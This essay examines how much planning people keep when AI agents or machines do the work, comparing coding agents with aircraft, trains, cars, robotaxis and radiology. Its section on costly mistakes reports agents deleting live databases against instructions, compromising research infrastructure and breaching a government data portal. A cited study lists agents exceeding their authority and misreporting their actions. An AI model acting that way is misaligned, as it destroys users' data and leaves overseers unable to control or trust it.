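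Google DeepMind's figures look more conservative. In October, the company reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But a person can steer a change by writing one sentence at the start or by correcting every line. The 88% includes both, so it doesn't mean that people planned 88% of the work. The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since AI can speed up work that people still direct.

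The three companies measure different things, so ranking them by autonomy would be a mistake. OpenAI counts tasks finished without help, Anthropic counts work that Claude leads, and Google DeepMind counts changes that a person touched. Only OpenAI and Anthropic give figures for more than one date, and in both cases people handed more work to agents within months. I would not expect such a quick change if people were settling into a lasting role as planners of agents' work, although they could still do so later, planning in less detail than they do today.

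### What it would cost to read everything

Two rewrites of large programs in 2026 show what a company gives up if it insists on close review. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that Anthropic owns, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports the engineer's figure of about $120,000 for the AI and an estimate that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

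The GitHub bill comes to 15 cents a line. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and costs $100 an hour, reviewing each line would cost 25 cents, more than having the AI write it. Reviewing the whole program would cost $200,000 and take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. At the same speed, reviewing Bun would take more than 1,300 hours, about five times the 264 hours in 11 days.

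A manager who faces those numbers has a strong reason to rely on automated tests. If a team of five at $200,000 each a year had needed 18 months, the old way would have cost GitHub $1.5 million. One engineer at the same salary for three and a half months, plus the AI, comes to about $180,000. The team size and salaries are assumptions, and supporting staff would add to the second figure, but there would still be a saving even if the work were quite inefficient or both figures were well off.

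However, rewrites are easy to delegate. The old program already settles what the new one has to do, so nobody has to decide which features customers want, and software can compare the two programs. The examples are therefore good evidence that cost pressure discourages people from reading the work, but much weaker evidence that it discourages them from choosing the work's aims.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review also became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and that the company compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose writing takes 80% of the time on a project and review takes 20%. If writing becomes ten times faster, the project takes 28% as long as before. Review then accounts for 71% of the remaining time, so any further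 saving has to come mainly from reducing review time.

At the largest scale, it is impractical for people to approve every action. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000 actions. Spending one second on each decision would have taken more than 1,700 people working full time.

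### What companies changed after costly mistakes

A serious, visible mistake is the event most likely to make a company reverse this trend. Five cases from the past few years show how companies responded to such mistakes.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, pointed to its one-click restore feature, and promised a mode in which users could discuss a plan with the agent without letting it change the code.

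A similar incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said a coding agent had erased the company's live database and the attached backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the hosting provider, Railway. The agent had found an access token that allowed far more than the token's original purpose required. Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

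In a more serious incident that summer, agents compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On July 20, after discovering this, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which it trained the agents, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models intended for release for two weeks, while staff hardened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended automated monitoring.

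An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable". Also in September, OpenAI said it would start publishing regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models. The people affected did not know about the breach for three months, so during that time it could not change how much they trusted agents.

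Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that brought people back. In 2024, it said an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began to recruit people so that customers could always reach one. It kept the assistant, which by the company's count was doing the work of 853 agents by late 2025.

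| Case | Main remedies | Effect on who plans |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate databases, easy restoration, a planning mode | Users can plan first if they choose to |
| PocketOS | Recovered data, delayed deletion | None |
| OpenAI's research systems | Temporary pause, restrictions, monitoring | People decided when work could resume |
| Medicare portal | Public reporting, plans for tighter rules | None so far |
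| Klarna | Human staff alongside the assistant | Customers can choose a person |

Replit's planning mode comes closest to supervision at an intermediate level of detail, and it is optional. Klarna divided its work by customer, so either a person or the assistant can handle a request from start to finish, and neither chooses subgoals for the other. The other remedies were mostly backups, permissions and automated limits, the kinds of controls insurers prefer.

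Such remedies can even lead companies to let agents take more steps between reviews. In the checkpoint model, with a $20 review and a 1% error rate, the best spacing doubles from 63 steps to about 126 if backups and restricted permissions cut the damage per step from $1 to 25 cents. A company that adds these protections after a database is deleted therefore has less reason to keep a person watching than it had before the accident.

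OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that restricting one system can move work to another. After early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, the company confined the model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power it gave to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while its allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that researchers found other uses for the idle computers.

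Five well-known cases are a poor sample, because companies rarely announce that they have told staff to check more, and a small firm that goes back to reviewing every result leaves no public record. The cases suggest that the prominent remedies were technical, but human checking may still increase after some accidents.

### What users say, and what they do

Less dramatic failures are more common, and users complain about them. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, published between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to help sort the complaints into 23 kinds of delegation failure, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect. The failures include exceeding the authority the user gave, misreporting what the agent did, and spending time and money without making progress.

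Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 failures in 4,367 Reddit posts, or 2.7% of the total. The 2.7% is not a failure rate, because people post about what annoys or surprises them. Nearly three quarters of the 4,367 posts also came from three communities centered on coding, and the classifier missed about a third of the labels that human readers assigned. The researchers used Reddit to find out what kinds of failure exist, then asked 73 experienced users about specific scenarios to learn how common and serious each one was.

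Mittal and colleagues' most important result for how much work people delegate at once is that users considered the more severe failures harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who merely found it plausible. If users are right, the errors that prompt them to supervise agents more closely may not be the most harmful ones. An agent that runs for an hour without making progress, one of the most commonly experienced failures, annoys its user immediately, while one that quietly oversteps its authority may do more harm without losing any of the user's trust. Mittal and colleagues also cite research in which users regretted a delegation because the agent had exceeded its authority, even though they rated the result a success.

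That suggests that some people care about control for its own sake and would still want it if agents made fewer errors. But one Reddit user, whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, supervised most of an agent's actions and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone. For someone in that position, continuing to supervise as closely is less attractive than going back to working by hand, looking for a better agent, or no longer watching.

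OpenAI's researchers are one of the few groups for whom there is evidence of both what they think of agents and how they use them. In interviews for the November report, they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", or low-quality output, The Rundown AI reports. They also credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra. Yet the median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once.

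Their stated preferences were not very cautious either. In a survey of 101 people for the same report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This is limited evidence, because the question was hypothetical and these researchers build the product and don't pay for it. Still, they evidently don't see the agents' poor judgment as a reason to use them less. They may see it as a reason to keep choosing the ideas themselves, though one of them had "no confidence" that people would remain better at this.

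## Partial automation in aircraft, trains and cars

AI agents have not been in wide use long enough to show whether people will have a lasting role in planning the agents' work. Aircraft, trains and cars have longer records of automation. Machines now do much of the driving and flying, and people have stayed on board for decades in some cases and only a few years in others.

### Aircraft

Before takeoff, an airline crew enters a route into the flight computer as a series of points, with altitudes and speeds. The autopilot then flies from one point to the next and can land if the aircraft and runway have suitable equipment. If an air traffic controller asks for a new heading, a pilot sets it and the autopilot makes the turn. The pilots choose each piece of the flight and the machine flies it, although controllers and airline dispatchers do some of the planning. This makes airliners probably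 the longest-running example of an intermediate grain, where people plan the work in pieces and a machine carries out each one.

The crew also decides what to do when the plan stops working, including how to avoid a storm, whether to shut down an engine and where to divert.

This division of work has lasted while the crew has shrunk. In the 1950s, a long-distance airliner could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems. Better radios, navigation equipment and computerized monitoring replaced all but the pilots. Unions slowed the removal of the flight engineer, and several American airlines flew the Boeing 737 with a crew of three for more than a decade, even though regulators had certified it for two in 1967. In 1981, a presidential task force concluded that two were enough for the new generation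 of airliners, and new designs have had a standard crew of two since then.

European rules now require two pilots on all commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long-haul flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns sleeping. Manufacturers have proposed a cheaper arrangement, called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but the proposal would leave one pilot alone for up to about two and a half hours.

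The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, drew on interviews, a large survey and two experiments in flight simulators. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They found several problems:

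- The lone pilot has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated flight, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.
- A colleague notices within about 90 seconds, on average, that a pilot has become incapacitated. Current sensors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
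- People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.
- Healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, and the lone pilot can't leave the seat.

These are good reasons to keep the rule for now, but they don't prove that one pilot would be unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all the systems they plan to add, and one experiment found no effect of recent sleep on how crews performed. EASA limits its conclusion to current cockpit designs. It wants manufacturers to prove new technology in two-pilot flights first, and says a "Smart Cockpit" might later make other arrangements possible.

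The safety case for a second pilot depends less on the reliability of the autopilot than on that of the other pilot. A better autopilot doesn't stop a pilot from falling ill or misreading a chart, so the second pilot remains useful until the aircraft can manage without any pilot, at least in an emergency. Small aircraft have come closer to this. Since 2020, some have had a certified system that picks an airport and lands the plane if the pilot can't.

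Airlines are also under little cost pressure to make the change. Rutten and colleagues reviewed the main categories of airline costs and expected the change to affect few of them. It could save money if regulators let two pilots work longer flights, but they saw no sign that regulators would. Invented figures can illustrate why airlines might not press harder. If a second pilot costs $250 per hour and the aircraft carries 150 passengers, removing that pilot saves each passenger $1.67 per hour. By comparison, removing a taxi driver who earns $25 per hour saves a lone passenger the full $25.

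Unions have campaigned hard for the two-pilot rule and claim some of the credit for it. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the United Nations' aviation body that automation "cannot compensate" for the missing pilot without compromising safety. AFM.aero (2025) attributes EASA's pause partly to union opposition. However, EASA's stated reasons are about safety, and the history of the 737 suggests that unions can delay a smaller crew for years without preventing it. The study can't fully explain the pause either. According to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025), the agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 in January, months before the study's final report came out, though it may have known the interim results.

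There is less evidence that passengers keep the second pilot in place. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight with no pilot, and 17% said they were likely to. But passengers might react differently to one pilot, particularly if the second were asleep a few meters away, as pilots sometimes are on long flights today.

The most convincing explanation is that regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a pilot, and airlines would gain too little from removing one to treat that proof as urgent.

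### Trains

Railway engineers use *grades of automation* to describe who does what on a train.

| Grade | What the train does | What staff on board do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal | Drive the train | Many main lines |
| 2 | Drives and stops between stations | Start the train, work the doors and take over after a fault | Victoria line, London, since 1968 |
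| 3 | Runs without a driver in a cab | Work the doors and drive in an emergency | Docklands Light Railway, London, since 1987 |
| 4 | Runs with no staff on board | Nothing | Lille metro, since 1983 |

The Victoria line has kept the same basic division of work for 58 years, but its drivers don't plan. Staff in a control center set the timetable and the routes, and the driver mostly looks after the doors and stands by in case something goes wrong. A partly automated job can therefore last for decades even if the person doing it chooses no subgoals.

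Some reasons for keeping a driver are technical. A metro in a closed tunnel with doors along the platform edge rarely meets anything unexpected, but a train on open track may meet a fallen tree, a trespasser or a car on a level crossing. Many old stations have curved platforms that make it hard to see whether the doors are clear, and London's narrow deep tunnels have no walkway beside the train for evacuation.

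Operators can overcome many of these obstacles by spending money. Line 1 of the Paris Métro opened in 1900 and became fully driverless in 2012, after the operator fitted platform doors, bought new trains and negotiated other jobs for the drivers. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless ore trains over hundreds of miles of open track, through country where few people live.

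A leaked Transport for London assessment put the cost of converting the Underground to driverless trains at about £7 billion. If that removed 3,500 drivers who cost £80,000 a year each, it would save £280 million a year and take 25 years to pay for itself, before interest. It would take longer if attendants replaced some of the drivers. New lines avoid most of this cost, which helps to explain why many cities build driverless lines while keeping drivers on their old ones.

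Labor agreements also keep people on trains that could technically run without them. New York's L line has signals that allow trains to drive themselves, but each train has carried both an operator and a conductor. When the transit authority tried to run some L trains without conductors in 2005, an arbitrator ruled that this broke its contract with the union. Those trains still had an operator, so open track and old platforms can't explain the outcome.

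A rule that sets a minimum crew size passes the hundredfold test as written, but it can change with the government. In 2019, the US Federal Railroad Administration withdrew a proposal to require two-person crews on freight trains because it lacked reliable evidence that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024, under a different president, the agency required two people on most trains.

A visible accident in Washington, D.C., set automation back for longer than any AI incident has so far. The city's metro trains had mostly driven themselves since 1976. In June 2009, one train ran into another and nine people died. Investigators blamed a fault in the equipment that detects trains on the track. The metro went back to manual driving and did not begin to restore automatic driving until December 2024, so even this accident only delayed automation. A software company that gave up automation for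 15 years would probably lose its customers, but passengers in Washington had no other metro to choose.

### Cars

SAE International, an engineering body, divides driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when the car asks. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted area and conditions.

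Supervised driving at Level 2 is spreading quickly. S&P Global (2026) expects it to become the main form of automation in private cars by 2030. *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* (Chilton, 2026) reports that BMW will extend its system to city and country roads in Germany from 2027. In some of these systems, the driver still has to approve individual maneuvers. BMW's motorway assistant, for example, changes lanes after the driver confirms with a glance. But international rules now let approved Level 2 systems start lane changes by themselves, as long as they monitor the driver's attention.

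Mercedes has moved away from Level 3 automation. Its Drive Pilot was the only Level 3 system for private cars in the United States, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. It arrived in late 2023, worked only up to 40 mph and was available only in California and Nevada. Mercedes left it out of the revised 2026 S-Class and offered a more capable Level 2 system instead. WardsAuto reported that, at that point, the company still planned a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. According to a Chinese news item, 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026), by November 2026 the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. He expected Level 4 after 2030.

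BMW dropped its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series in the same year. The system cost €5,110 in Germany and worked at speeds up to 60 km/h, but not in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C. BMW's Level 2 system for the iX3 costs €1,450. According to BMWBlog, BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said demand had been too low to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its Level 3 program in 2025.

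S&P Global attributes the limited adoption of Level 3 systems to high costs, limited usefulness, weak demand, slow regulation and liability. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible, but at Level 3 the manufacturer is liable while the system is driving. These explanations come mostly from manufacturers and the analysts who follow them, and a company may rather blame weak demand than admit that its technology was not good enough. Still, the publicly known prices and restrictions make the lack of demand easy to believe.

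The need to hand control back helps explain the high cost. Under the United Nations rules for Level 3, a driver normally gets at least ten seconds to respond. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 meters in that time, and it must stop itself if the driver doesn't react. The manufacturer therefore needs backup steering, brakes and power, much as it would for a car with no driver. But the owner still can't sleep or send the car off empty, so the manufacturer pays for much of a driverless car but can't sell its main benefits.

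### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. By September 2026, it was open to the public in 14 cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) lists Denver, San Diego and Tampa as the latest. Sacra put the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in early November. Waymo was then giving over half a million rides a week, and its cars were covering about 6 million driverless miles a week by November 24, according to FutureSearch.

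The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

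Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. They show 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo chose the method, but the analysis uses crash reports that companies must file with the government, so other researchers can repeat much of it.

Both comparisons have gaps. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, and that fewer people can get hurt in a car that is often empty. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. But empty seats can't easily explain the lower number of police-reportable crashes, because many of those crashes cause damage but no injuries.

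People still help the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car contacts remote staff when it needs information, and its software can accept or reject their advice. The staff don't monitor the cars continuously. In February, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The service then gave about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of remote staff time on average, while a human driver might need half an hour. This suggests that little driving labor remains, though the figure leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

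In a Waymo car, the passenger chooses the destination, and the car plans and drives the route and decides when to consult a person. People have handed over this much of the driving even though the cars are far from a hundred times safer than human drivers. By Waymo's own figures, they have five to six times fewer injury crashes.

Regulators could have required many more remote staff. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly for safety and partly because officials feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs, according to Human Progress. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty in February instead of 70. China has since relaxed the requirement.

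A serious accident helped to end the robotaxi service run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and rival of Waymo. In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo kept expanding, and the accident did not bring human drivers back across the industry.

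### Whether the middle is the hardest place to stay

A popular explanation for the failure of Level 3 is that people can't stay alert with nothing to do. Vigilance experiments support the worry, and the distracted Uber safety driver in Arizona is the usual example. Fortune (2021) reported that BMW had postponed an earlier Level 3 system over safety concerns.

If the difficulty of paying attention decided which systems survived, Level 2 should have failed before Level 3, because it demands more attention from the driver. Level 2 requires someone to watch the road while the car does most of the work, and IIHS warns that this monotony leads to fatigue and too much trust. In Germany, a driver using Level 3 could legally watch a film or read a book in slow traffic, as heise online's *Autonomous Driving* notes, and only had to be ready to take over.

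Level 2 systems remain on sale because their weaknesses cost the manufacturer less. They are cheap, work on many roads and leave the driver responsible for most mistakes. IIHS research published in 2024 found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes, yet people continue to buy them. Liability thus keeps a person in the driver's seat but does not ensure that the person supervises the system well.

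Trains and aircraft also suggest that partial automation can last. A driver on the Victoria line has little to do between stations, but the train's automatic protection prevents most collisions even if the driver's mind wanders. Pilots have more decisions to make, and each has a colleague who can notice a mistake. Partial automation seems hardest to sustain when the machine must be nearly good enough to work alone, but its owner still has to pay for a person or can't use the time it frees.

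### How far this applies to AI agents

The cockpit is the most encouraging example for anyone who wants people to keep planning, but most of what keeps pilots there is missing from office work. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before an airline can remove a pilot. Change is also slow because new cockpits take years to design and certify, and aircraft stay in service for decades. A company needs no such approval to use an office agent, and the developer may replace the underlying model a few months later.

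Physical harm widens the difference between transport and AI agents' work. Investigators examine serious crashes and publish the causes, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. An agent's bookkeeping mistake leaves no physical evidence to examine. Without records like those from crash investigations, regulators would find it much harder to show that removing a person had made the work less safe.

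Accounting is also more like a taxi service than an airline in its labor costs. Human review can be a large share of the cost of an agent's work, whereas the second pilot on a full airliner adds little to each passenger's fare. Accounting firms should therefore face more cost pressure to remove the reviewer than airlines have faced to remove the second pilot.

Checkpoints are much more practical for office agents than Level 3 was for cars, because an agent can wait for a person. An accounting agent can stop after the bank reconciliation, save its work and wait until morning, so the accountant needn't watch it or take over within seconds. A car on a motorway can't wait 20 minutes for its driver to understand the situation. But the ability to wait would also suit an arrangement like Waymo's, with one accountant answering occasional questions from dozens of agents that plan their own work.

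Developers may also sell AI agents the way carmakers sell Level 2 driving systems. The agent would do nearly everything, but the developer would tell the customer to review its work and leave the customer responsible if nobody did. That would keep a person formally in charge for a long time, as it has in cars, even if the person no longer chose the subgoals.

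## Partial automation in medicine, trading and elevators

Radiologists, like the drivers of partly automated cars, are still responsible for work they share with software. In other fields, people kept the job of sedating patients because a machine meant to do it sold poorly, algorithms took over placing stock trades, and elevator operators almost disappeared.

### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

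In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. A longer version of the quote, in Inside Story, adds that it might take ten.

Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their number has grown by about 10% since the forecast, and that their average pay rose 9% in 2025 to $571,000. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the government expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

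Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis, and on that he was at least partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a model released in 2017 that could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most models look for a single condition, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital.

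Radiology jobs have grown partly because radiologists do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had halved their reading time, each radiologist could have handled about 22% more patients. The number of cases rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so demand alone would have absorbed the gain. The gain would be much larger for radiologists who work from home and read scans nearly all day. If reading takes 90% of their time, halving it would let them handle 82% more patients.

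Demand for scans also grows when they become cheaper and faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 98% more productive at reading CT scans. American doctors responded to quicker results by ordering more scans, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Demand helps to explain why radiologists still have jobs, but not why they still read every scan. Rules and contracts explain that better:

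- **Approval.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves assistive software if it performs as well as a product already on sale. Software that works without a doctor must also show that it will refuse any scan outside its competence.
- **Payment.** Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that left the reading to software would save the radiologist's time but lose the payment.
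- **Malpractice.** More than 38% of radiologists have faced a malpractice suit, according to a survey in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). Mousa reports that insurers' contracts now often cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician".

Unlike most AI exclusions, the malpractice clause treats supervised and unsupervised work differently. As long as insurers keep the clause, hospitals have a reason to keep a doctor involved in every reading, however accurate the software becomes. AJMC (2026) notes that doctors also remain largely legally responsible for readings they make with AI. The clause and the payment rule both require a physician's reading, but neither sets a minimum time for it.

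Payment rules can also encourage hospitals to add software to human work, whether or not it helps. In 2001, Medicare began paying an extra $7 for each mammogram (breast X-ray) that radiologists read with computer-aided detection, early software that marked suspicious areas. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare ended the supplement in 2018. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Medicare approved a new add-on payment for hospitals that use a tool from the company Aidoc to find urgent cases among CT scans.

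### A trial that nearly halved the reading

Swedish breast screening has gone further in reducing human work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. The radiologists could see the score from the start but had instructions to finish their own reading before turning on the marks, which is a mild form of making people decide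 first.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

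Interval cancers are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round. They were the trial's main outcome, because extra detections would be less reassuring if the new process also missed dangerous tumors more often. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower with AI. The difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. But that range excludes an increase of 20% or more, which the trial was designed to rule out.

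These results are strong, but they come from 16 radiologists, one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The average number of readings per woman fell from 2.07 to 1.15, but at least one radiologist still read every examination. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads. Further reductions in readings would require software to report some examinations without a radiologist. The trial did not test this, but if software alone had reported the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, about 24,000 readings would have remained, 78% fewer than under the standard process.

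### Scans that no radiologist reads

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that does something similar. The software reports mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the potential saving is large.

The evidence for letting AI clear mammograms alone is weaker than the evidence from Sweden. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that Vara's main supporting study, which covered 463,094 women in Germany, tested AI as an aid to radiologists. The radiologists also chose when to use it, so the comparison was not randomized.

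Certification does not require anyone to use the software, and national guidelines can forbid its use. Germany's screening program requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Vara does not expect immediate adoption. Its safety system tracks cancer detection and callbacks at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures go outside set limits. Vara presents this as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. That is a generous interpretation, because software does the monitoring until something goes wrong.

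AI already reads some chest X-rays autonomously. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been certified in Europe since 2022. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a Copenhagen test in which ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all examinations. Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* says that at one large Lithuanian clinic, AI reports up to 80% of routine healthy X-rays by itself. That figure comes from the seller, and a clinic probably sees healthier patients than the Copenhagen hospitals did.

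In 2018, the United States allowed an AI system called IDx-DR to diagnose eye damage from diabetes without a doctor, using photographs of the retina. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it. Its maker compensates clinics for harm from the software's mistakes if they have followed the approved instructions. This removes much of the clinics' liability, so they have one less reason to keep a doctor involved.

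Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, would like to go further. He said in March 2026 that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He wants AI to do the first reading and radiologists to check whatever it flags. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that readings by AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients.

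Another hospital executive, David Lubarsky, said that his system's AI was wrong about only three in 10,000 negative results among women who were not at high risk. That rate is low partly because cancer is rare. A program that declared every woman in the Swedish trial healthy would have been wrong about 70 times in 10,000, which is still much higher than the rate Lubarsky reported.

Katz's remarks are good evidence that radiologists in New York still read normal mammograms more because of the rules than because of doubts about the technology. They also show how much pressure there is to change those rules. Under his plan, radiologists would still read the difficult scans, and rising demand might keep them all employed, so employment figures could hardly change.

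### A sedation machine that few hospitals bought

Sedasys, a machine from a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, so in the United States an anesthesia professional normally gives it. With Sedasys, the team doing the examination set the dose. The machine monitored the patient's breathing, oxygen and heart, and repeatedly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If the patient stopped responding or the oxygen level fell, the machine reduced or stopped the drug.

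An advisory panel backed the machine in 2009, but the FDA rejected it the following year. Johnson & Johnson appealed and won approval in May 2013. Hospitals could use Sedasys only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults during these examinations, and they had to have an anesthesia professional immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in March 2016, citing poor sales.

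The anesthesiologists' professional society opposed the machine early on, which may have contributed to the strict conditions on its use. A hospital saves less by using a machine if it still has to keep an anesthesia professional nearby. But the society later helped write guidance for using the machine, and by then hospitals were free to buy it. The common explanation that anesthesiologists made the machine fail to protect their income therefore seems incomplete.

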